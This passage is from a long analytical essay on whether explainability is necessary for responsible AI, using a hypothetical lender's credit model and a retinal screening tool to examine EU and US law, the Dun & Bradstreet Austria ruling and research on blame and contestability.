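If the men average 0.64 and the women 0.56, the gap is 0.08. The lender might find that job tenure accounts for 0.06 of it, income for 0.02 and missed payments for none. If these figures accurately reflect how the model works, the lender has reason to ask whether job tenure should have so much influence.

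Explaining every decision is therefore not sufficient for responsible AI. This counts against the title of Baker and Xiang's paper more than against its argument, since a foundation can be necessary without being sufficient. But explanation wasn't strictly necessary here either. The lender could have retrained the ensemble without job tenure, counted the refusals again and seen the gap shrink. Baker and Xiang might reply that this experiment also explains the model. If every experiment on a model counts as explanation, though, their claim is nearly true by definition and gives organisations no reason to buy an explanation tool.

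### A medical tool that nobody can explain

A medical example is a harder test of the claim that explanation is necessary. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and nobody can say how the network reaches its answers. The hospital uses it only for this task, has tested it on patients from several regions, and has compared it with ordinary screening in a trial that measured how many patients kept their sight. Staff audit its results every month and can switch it off.

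Philosophers of medicine who defend such tools cite aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that remain uncertain. Experienced doctors also adjust treatments for age or other illnesses using judgement they can't fully explain, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on.

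These philosophers add that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but stopped early because more of them developed cancer than in the comparison group. The philosophers conclude that when causes are this poorly understood, doctors should rely on evidence that a tool works, and that a general rule in favour of simpler models would harm patients.

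The size of the harm depends on the difference in accuracy. If 500 of 10,000 patients have the eye disease, a network that detects 95% of cases finds 475, while a simpler model that detects 90% finds 450. If both models gave the same number of false alarms, the hospital would miss 25 more people by choosing the one it could understand. If the simpler model were just as accurate, as Rudin reports is common with structured data, choosing it would not cause this harm.

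The usual counterexample is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk, a problem doctors caught by reading the model. Defenders of opaque tools reply that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs intensive treatment. They would approve a model only for the exact decision on which someone has tested it. This is a good rule, but it works only if someone notices when the tested decision differs from the one the model will be used for. A test on past records would have shown the pneumonia model to be accurate. A trial might have revealed the danger, but later than reading the model did, and perhaps only after patients had been harmed.

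Doctors may also gain from approximate explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that these can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify AI-assisted decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explainability.

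Using the retina tool seems responsible as long as the hospital keeps testing it. A drug's molecule stays the same, but the network's accuracy could fall without anyone noticing if the hospital replaces its cameras or starts to see different patients. The hospital therefore has to know how and on whom it tested the tool, and someone has to be in charge of acting on the results. Those are matters of transparency and accountability, and the hospital can manage both without explaining any single output.

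The same reasoning works less well for the lender. At the hospital, an eye specialist can catch a mistake about an individual patient by examining the photograph independently and overruling the network. The lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Its audits can measure mistakes among the people it approved, but when it wrongly refuses someone, the reasons for the decision may be the only thing anyone can check. Explanation is close to necessary where people must contest individual decisions and no later outcome will show who was right. Elsewhere it is often useful, but organisations can sometimes do without it.

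### How the US government uses the term

A government body can also use the phrase "responsible AI" without asking for explanations. The US defence department used to connect the term with ethics. The Department of the Air Force describes an earlier plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, as a guide to integrating AI responsibly under ethical principles.

In January 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy containing a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). The section bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and requires models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity and 180 days to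 add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services.

The strategy contains no formal definition of responsible AI, but the department did change what the label covers and ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line. The strategy never mentions explainability, and it uses the word "interpretable" only once, to describe the results that a project on military deterrence should produce.

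The strategy doesn't list responsible AI among the "blockers" it aims to eliminate, although Defense One (2026), a trade publication, reported that it did. Its passage on blockers covers obstacles in areas such as data sharing, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and responsible AI comes later under its own heading. The strategy may still remove checks in practice. Microsoft's 2022 standard counts restrictions on use as part of responsible AI, whereas the department's version tells officials to buy models without restrictions that could limit lawful military use.

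The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, applies to the military and intelligence agencies. The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "responsible use" of AI, but the memorandum doesn't define responsible AI or mention explainability. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties and requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, comes closest to requiring that someone understand the model, but developers can shape a model's behaviour through training without being able to explain it. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. The hospital in the example can already do this with its unexplained retina tool.

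## What the law requires when it asks for an explanation

The refused loan would fall under different laws in the European Union and the United States. The lender's duties depend less on what it calls its system than on who is asking, whether a person took part in the decision, and whether the reasons it gives are the real ones. The relevant provisions don't use explainability or interpretability as a test, and they don't mention responsible AI.

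The table lists the main duties as they stand in December 2026. In the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses one. GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Position for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation controlling the data owes the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | In force |
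| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer a system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must build a system that people can effectively oversee | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an explanation of the decision | Unclear |
| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | The creditor owes the refused applicant specific reasons | In force |

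### The logic involved in a credit score

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Paragraph 1(h) adds the right to information about the logic of automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers. Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions such a right only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that isn't binding by itself.

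The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet could not avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that the operator had made the final choice, because the court had held in the SCHUFA case of 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (Mondaq) explains.

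The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind CK's score. The company had sent her the score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it refused to add to this, citing a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that she couldn't understand her score from this information. CK then tried to enforce the ruling, but the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more.

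CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the company's account was false as well as lacking in detail. According to the information sent to CK, her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert listed the minimum the company should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

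The CJEU held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation is no excuse for withholding an explanation. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a kind Rudin considers often unhelpful. The company also had to explain why its actual profiling differed from the result it had reported to her.

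Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret, but the court ruled out that blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores. A judge can therefore check an explanation against material that the applicant never sees.

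Suppose the lender acts on its scores automatically, so that Article 15(1)(h) applies. With the scorecard, the lender can send the applicant the points, the total and the pass mark, and add that a clean payment record would have been enough to get the loan. This formula is simple enough to send in full, but a scorecard of four hundred lines would need a summary.

For the ensemble, the SHAP list shows which inputs counted for and against the applicant. To report what a clean record would have changed, the lender has to run the ensemble once more with a clean record, which gives 0.52 and an approval. That result is closer to what the court described than the SHAP list is. If the lender sends the list anyway, it must be faithful, because the applicant has a right to the principles "actually applied".

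A description of the lender's procedures would not meet the requirement, because the "procedure" in the judgment is the one applied to the person's data. A letter could accurately describe in detail how the lender trained its ensemble, who approved it and how often auditors test it, without telling the person that missed payments affected the decision.

The counterfactual standard still gives the lender some choice over which counterfactual to report. Suppose the ensemble would also have approved the applicant with 30% more income. The lender could report this and leave out the missed payments, which might belong to somebody else. The letter would be true, but the applicant would have no reason to suspect an error. Article 15 separately entitles them to a copy of their data, so they could still find the error if they thought to look.

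The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate part of its digital reform package. The European Parliament was still considering them in August 2026, according to *AI Act*, an article by Kowalski (2026) for the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Three duties in the AI Act

The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses in its Annex III. A lender that built its own ensemble would be both provider and deployer, while one that bought an ensemble from a vendor would be only the deployer.

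Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Deployers don't have to be able to interpret the model itself, so a lender could use an ensemble that nobody can follow, as long as its staff know what a score of 0.35 means, how often such scores are wrong and for which applicants they are unreliable. This requirement is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to Rudin's. The scorecard makes compliance easier, but its provider must still supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. A SHAP list could help staff make sense of one score, but it wouldn't give them that information.

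Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions available "interpretation tools", which would include SHAP. Neither a scorecard nor a SHAP list is enough alone, because a clerk who understands a score may have no authority to reject it. The lender's procedures matter more here than under the GDPR, since somebody has to train the clerk and grant that authority, and written procedures help only if the lender follows them.

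Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so in lending it would mainly be used when a clerk who has seen the system's score refuses a loan.

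For such a refusal, Article 86 requires the lender to explain both the main elements of the decision and the role of the AI system. The scorecard or a faithful SHAP list would supply the main elements, such as the income and the missed payments, but not the system's role. The lender would have to add, for instance, that the ensemble recommended refusal and that the clerk could have approved the loan but didn't. A description of procedures could cover the system's role but omit the income and the missed payments.

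The clerk's involvement wouldn't take the ensemble outside the high-risk class. Kowalski reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A scorecard may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers only AI systems. Its definition of an AI system excludes rules written entirely by hand, and points derived from a logistic regression are a borderline case. A lender with a very simple model might therefore owe no explanation under this Act.

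### When the AI Act's duties begin

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026), took effect. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

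Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows general application starting in August 2026, except for provisions that have their own start dates. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since then.

Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The Omnibus also reworded Article 111(2). Under that provision, if a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Every credit-scoring system now in use reached the market before December 2027. If this exemption extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, a private lender that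 never significantly changes its ensemble may never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court may read the exemption more narrowly, but a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 today.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have a more specific duty to explain refusals, whether or not they use AI. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. According to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Consumer Compliance Outlook), a lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them.

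The lender must give applicants the principal reasons for its decision. Saying only that they missed the qualifying score, or citing internal standards, is not enough. Telling an applicant "you scored 40 and needed 55" would therefore breach the rule, even if the statement is true and the score comes from a model that anyone can follow.

The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender could report "income" and "missed payments" from the scorecard.

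The lender could draw the same two reasons from the SHAP list, if the list is faithful to the model. Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method for picking the principal reasons. One accepted method compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and SHAP similarly measures each factor's contribution relative to an average score. A bare list of factors therefore fits the US rule better than the GDPR, which lets a person ask how the lender used the data.

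Using a standard form doesn't exempt lenders from the accuracy requirement. Under Regulation B, ticking the closest reason on a sample form is insufficient if the lender didn't use that factor, according to the text checked in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

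In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that using complex algorithms didn't excuse them from giving specific principal reasons, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) applied the rule on sample forms to AI. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the regulation applied to complex models, but the regulation still requires accurate reasons.

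A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when a new rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. None of the rule's three main changes concerns the reasons for refusal. The lender that refused far more women than men, though both were equally likely to repay, must still give every refused applicant accurate reasons, but the gap alone no longer violates Regulation B, though other laws may still apply. A lender can therefore meet its duty to explain while leaving a disparity that many frameworks for responsible AI would require it to address.

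### A review of policies on explainability

Before the AI Act was final, *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) examined how governments in the EU, US and UK used the concept of explainability. The paper sorted official documents from 2018 onwards into communications, reports, regulations and standards. It compared how they treated explainability and related ideas such as transparency, then looked for gaps between the policies and research on explanations.

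Nannini and colleagues found that AI policies in the EU, US and UK often relied on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". They rarely specified who needed an explanation, for what purpose or of what kind. The review found that the EU's GDPR set no baseline for a sufficient explanation. A European Parliament committee had proposed adding a right to an explanation to the AI Act, covering the decision procedure, the main parameters and the input data, but member states' representatives left it out of their November 2022 draft. US policy mostly promoted innovation, and NIST's framework included little of the detail in its earlier research papers. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute had published thorough guidance in 2020, but no binding standard had followed.

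This vagueness is why they warn about *ethics-washing*, the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing much. If a policy leaves the type of explanation to the provider, an uninterested provider can choose whatever is easiest. It can highlight the parts of a system that look compliant, or describe the system's general properties without telling people how to improve their situation. The problem is worse because researchers have found that many explanation methods are unfaithful or inconsistent, and that people may accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

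The review gives good evidence that policy documents were vague, but not that companies had exploited the vagueness. Nannini and colleagues inferred that risk from earlier research. They acknowledge that many of the documents were drafts. Their search covered AI policies from 2018 onwards, so it was poorly suited to finding older duties such as Regulation B's. CK's case is closer to direct evidence of exploitation. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a reassuring statement about equal weighting, and an enforcement authority accepted it. But a company willing to send inaccurate information might have done so under a precise definition too.

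Later law has addressed some of the criticisms. The GDPR now has a minimum standard for explanations, under which a formula alone is not enough but a relevant counterfactual may be. The final AI Act includes a right to an explanation, although it is unclear when that right will apply in practice. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people a right to information about significant automated decisions but relaxes the limits on making them.

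The criticism of providers' discretion still holds, because the AI Act doesn't define explainability or interpretability, and Article 13 leaves providers to judge how much transparency is enough, at least until the delayed standards arrive. ISO/IEC's TS 6254 can help providers describe what they have done, but meeting it doesn't prove compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues also hoped a proposed EU directive on AI liability would help settle who is responsible for bad explanations, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

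### Purpose and vocabulary

Vague terms do less harm when courts can work out what each duty is for, as the CJEU did in CK's case. The court found that the word used for "meaningful" has different senses across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch word suggests that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then concluded that the right to an explanation exists so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that without understanding the reasons, so they must get an explanation they can use.

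There is a strong case that the law doesn't need the vocabulary of computer science. EU laws exist in 24 official languages, and a fine distinction between "explainable" and "interpretable" might be lost in translation into some of them. The court also required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which is something like faithfulness, though it didn't use that word.

However, the ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour, in a dispute over €10 a month. In the meantime, the City of Vienna had interpreted the same duty and concluded that the company had met it. Most lenders' compliance staff and most refused applicants will never have a court interpret the law's wording for them. People who do receive an explanation may still not obtain redress.

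Courts are also limited by what the rules plainly allow. The CFPB's interpretation expressly frees US lenders from describing how a factor counted. An applicant might reasonably argue that reasons are meant to help people improve their applications, and that this requires knowing how much the missed payments mattered. But the agency would have to change its interpretation to require lenders to give that information, whether the duty is called "explainability" or "interpretability".

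## Whether mixing the terms weakens accountability

People who say that mixing the terms weakens accountability argue that an organisation can offer an explanation in place of testing, a named person responsible and redress, because its audience treats the words as equivalent. For example, a regulator might ask a lender how it makes sure that it uses AI responsibly, and the lender might reply that its system is explainable. If the regulator takes "explainable" to mean "responsible", it may end its inquiry without learning whether anyone tests the system for unfair refusals, who answers for it, or how an applicant can get a wrong decision reversed.

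The word did harm only if a different one would have changed the outcome. Suppose the supervisor would have asked for test results if the lender had said "we can give a reason for every refusal" instead of "explainable". Then "explainable" did some harm. But if a clerk lets a bad refusal stand because the SHAP list looks convincing, the clerk would have made the same mistake whatever the list was called. Nearly all the research is about this reliance on explanations, and very little is about vocabulary.

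Authors do mix the terms, sometimes harmlessly. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) treats transparency and accountability as one topic because its method for judging whether a system acted intentionally mainly helps people understand the system. The EU expert guidelines it cites list auditing and redress under accountability, and understanding a system provides neither. But the thesis explains the grouping, so it is unlikely to mislead a careful reader. By contrast, Kowald and colleagues define explainability by how well people understand a system and its decisions, and accountability by who is responsible for those decisions and whether anyone can step in when a decision causes harm.

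### How an explanation might shift blame

Philosophers call it a *responsibility gap* when an autonomous system causes harm but nobody had enough control over the system, or knew enough about it, to be fairly blamed. Supporters of explainable AI hope explanations will close the gap by letting people trace a decision back to the humans behind it. But Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations may widen it.

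Lima and colleagues start from the philosopher Scanlon's account of blame, in which we blame someone in response to the reasons behind what they did. A system that gives reasons appears to act on reasons, so people may blame it and lose sight of its makers. Lima and colleagues cite research showing that people already blame AI systems for harm, treat robots as having intentions, and rely too much on recommendations that come with explanations. Each finding makes part of the argument more plausible, but none of the studies compares the blame people assign to the same system with and without an explanation.

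The argument also applies to the person affected by a decision. A counterfactual explanation, such as "with no missed payments you would have got the loan", seems to put the applicant in control of the result. Onlookers may therefore conclude that the applicant is partly responsible for the refusal, even though the applicant didn't choose the model, its inputs or the pass mark. Some explanations give people nothing they can act on, such as telling them that they lack collateral when they can't get any. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people misused AI explanations, including people with a background in AI. This is good evidence that the control is often illusory, but it doesn't show that anyone holds the applicant responsible as a result. The control is also sometimes real, if limited, since an applicant who pays off the arrears may well get the loan next year.

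Finally, Lima and colleagues argue that designers, by which they mainly mean companies, could exploit both impressions. A company could emphasize the system's or the applicant's part in a decision to draw attention away from its own. They give the example of US employment law, which requires victims of deliberate discrimination to prove it. If explanations seem to equip people to do so, the burden of proof stays with those who neither control nor understand the system. Lima and colleagues argue that companies have the motive and opportunity to shift blame in this way, but they don't document one that has. The tactic could succeed only if explanations change whom people blame.

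Public blame is also different from accountability, because a court can hold the lender liable even if the public blames the software. Lima and colleagues accept this but reply that public opinion influences lawmakers, and that laws that ignore it may lose touch with the people they govern.

### Three experiments on blame

A year later, part of the same group tested whether explanations change how people assign blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 US residents recruited online. Each participant read a short story about an AI system that made a decision about a person called Taylor.

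| Study | Participants | Decision | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | A company's system rejects Taylor for a job | The explanation |
| 2 | 406 | A hospital's system classes Taylor as a non-critical patient | The explanation, and whether Taylor dies |
| 3 | 538 | As in study 2, with signs of a heart attack or kidney failure | As in study 2, and whether the story described the system as learning without explicit rules |

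The system gave either no explanation, an ordinary one or a discriminatory one. In the first study, the ordinary explanation was that Taylor lacked experience, and the discriminatory one was that Taylor was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user (the company or hospital) deserved.

In the first study, blame for the system did not differ significantly between the three versions of the story (p = 0.262), but the developer and the company received more blame when the explanation was discriminatory (p < 0.001 for both). The version accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer and 8% for the company. In the pooled data from all three studies, an ordinary explanation made no difference to how much blame anyone received. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer, somewhat less for the user,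 and hardly at all for the system.

These results count against the first part of the 2022 argument, that a system would attract more blame if it explained itself. They also weaken the idea that the system can serve as a scapegoat, because participants whose written answers treated the machine as blameworthy blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did, by about a third of a point. But the studies do not test the argument about affected people, because none of the reported measures covers blame for Taylor.

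An ordinary explanation also didn't make people blame the developer or the user more, so it didn't direct attention to the humans in charge as hoped. People reacted to what the explanation revealed, which means an explanation is most useful for accountability when it contains something the organisation would rather not disclose.

These results are not conclusive. The first study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably but could have missed a small one, although the pooled results make this less of a concern. The explanations were single sentences in plain language, and the participants judged a stranger's case. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its own mistake. Still, a direct test is better evidence than a chain of related findings, so these results should lower confidence in the 2022 argument.

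In 2022, Lima and colleagues suggested that explanations might have to state that the system has no intentions of its own, which now looks unnecessary. Their main proposal was to write duties for developers and users into law before anyone deploys a system, and the case for that doesn't depend on whom the public blames.

### What an explanation gives to a forum

A good argument on the other side is that nobody can be accountable without giving an account. An ombudsman who receives a complaint about the refused loan and knows only that the ensemble produced a score of 0.35 has little to ask about. But if a faithful SHAP list shows that missed payments counted heavily, the ombudsman can ask to see the payment records, find that they belong to someone else, and trace the error to the firm that supplied them. Baker and Xiang's view that responsible AI depends on explainability is most convincing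 in cases like this.

Bovens breaks accountability down into seven elements. The table applies them to the refused loan to show how far the explanation helped.

| Element | What the SHAP list contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | Nothing | A law or contract that gives the ombudsman a role |
| An obligation on the actor | Nothing | A duty to answer, since the lender could otherwise stay silent |
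| Explanation and justification | Some of the explanation | The lender's reasons for thinking the refusal was right |
| The actor's own conduct | A little, as a starting point | An account of how the lender chose, tested and supervised the model |
| The forum can ask questions | A subject for questions | Someone at the lender who has to reply |
| The forum can pass judgement | Evidence, if the list is faithful | A standard by which to judge the lender |
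| The actor may face consequences | Nothing | Power to order a correction or fine, or to get someone else to do so |

The list contributes to four of the seven elements and doesn't fully supply any of them. A lender that offers only an explanation therefore leaves out most of what accountability requires, including every element that could force it to change a decision. But without information, even a forum with wide powers may never find out what to change.

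Bovens counts bad publicity as a possible consequence, so the extra blame that participants assigned after a discriminatory explanation could matter even without a court case. But a lender that chooses a few sample explanations to post on its website isn't yet accountable to anyone, because Bovens requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward.

### Explanations from the other side of a dispute

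The ombudsman's case went well partly because the SHAP list was faithful. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones, where the party that provides the explanation stands to lose from it. A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation available, and so does a company building a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. But a bank that has refused a loan has little reason to give the customer material for challenging the refusal.

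This matters more if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complicated model's decisions generally have no single correct explanation that an outsider could demand. On a standard German credit dataset, a common kind of black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. An organisation can therefore choose explanations that make its system look good.

To check the explanations, an outside examiner has to be able to run cases through the model and see the results. But Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with this access can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing the ensemble's refusal rates for men and women. They conclude that the lender's explanations are then useless. Even access to the source code and training data wouldn't help much, because the examiner would still have no correct explanation to compare with the lender's.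 If society won't allow a black box's owner any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning the black box and using an inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

SHAP can still help the examiner find the cause of a gap that a test has revealed, so "useless" is too strong. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but it matters to them that the examiner designs and runs the tests. So their argument is mainly about who controls the explanation, and it doesn't rule out explanations that an independent party produces.

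The interests of the lender and the applicant also partly overlap, since neither gains when the lender turns away a good customer because of someone else's missed payments. The 2025 ruling in CK's case also lets courts and supervisory authorities compare an explanation with the company's own material, which reduces a lender's freedom in the few cases that get that far. Most applicants will have only the letter and can't query the model.

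### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Contesting a decision is the part of accountability that matters most to the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that people widely accept contestability as a goal of explanation, but few have spelled out what an explanation must do to achieve it. It describes an explanation as only a basis for contesting, because a challenge also depends on legal safeguards. If a clerk makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the clerk used the system's recommendation.

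*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates contesting a decision from *recourse*, in which people accept the decision and change their circumstances to get a better one. An applicant who is told "with no missed payments you would have got the loan" can use that explanation for recourse if they did miss payments, or to challenge the decision if they didn't.

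They hold the lender to its own standard. Let τ be the probability of repayment above which the lender means to approve a loan, and let p(x) be the true probability for people with the applicant's characteristics x. By the lender's own standard,

correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

The lender knows neither quantity exactly. It has a model, p̂, and a record of the applicant, x̃, so in practice

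actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

The decision can therefore be wrong because either the model or the record is inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that several standard explanations, even when combined with sound common sense, can't establish that either error occurred in a particular person's case. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, and the applicant rightly finds this absurd. Under certain conditions, this conflict between the explanation and common sense shows that the model is inaccurate for somebody with similar characteristics, but the refusal could still be correct for this applicant.

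They propose kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a *wrong record*. If the applicant proves that the missed payments belong to someone else and the ensemble outputs 0.52 without them, the lender has to approve the loan or doubt its own model. *Overruling evidence* is information that was not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. It can show that the person would repay even though the model's output was reasonable given its inputs.

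The remaining kind is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 such models, of which 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 are wrong about this person, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least this chance of being wrong:

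min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

This calculation assumes that the record is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its chosen model. A refused applicant can't infer a 30% chance that the refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved. The figure does show that the result depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of model, which is a reasonable ground for asking someone to review the decision.

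Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people see the data behind a decision and try other inputs in the model. An ordinary explanation is still useful because a lender may hold dozens of entries on each applicant, and a faithful list of the main factors can help people decide which entries to check first.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, and coded whether the people challenging a decision obtained evidence about the system, either its inputs and logic or only its outputs. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 where they had some evidence, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. In one successful case, the US employment regulator could show from a tutoring company's results that its hiring software filtered out applicants over 55, and the company settled for $365,000.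 Explanations that gave an exact score without the threshold or the factors behind it were about as useful as no explanation.

Stewart rightly declines to draw a causal conclusion from this striking contrast. Strong cases attract good lawyers, who are better at getting evidence. Another 17 cases without evidence had not yet ended. A single researcher did all the coding, and the coding rule may exaggerate the contrast in borderline cases. It counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a good case are more likely to manage anyway. Evidence also wasn't always enough. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability.

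No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether explanations help people who have something to contest. Researchers could give participants a mix of correct and incorrect refusals, explain only some of them, and compare how many errors participants get corrected with and without an explanation. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that explanations help people contest decisions rests on reasoning and on individual cases like CK's.

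### Whether the name makes a difference

The research on blame and contesting decisions studies the effects of explanations, not of the terms used for them. To test the effect of a term, researchers would need to describe the same system with different labels. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues did this with names for the technology in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021).

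In the first experiment, 397 people answered questions about one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. The term did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather.

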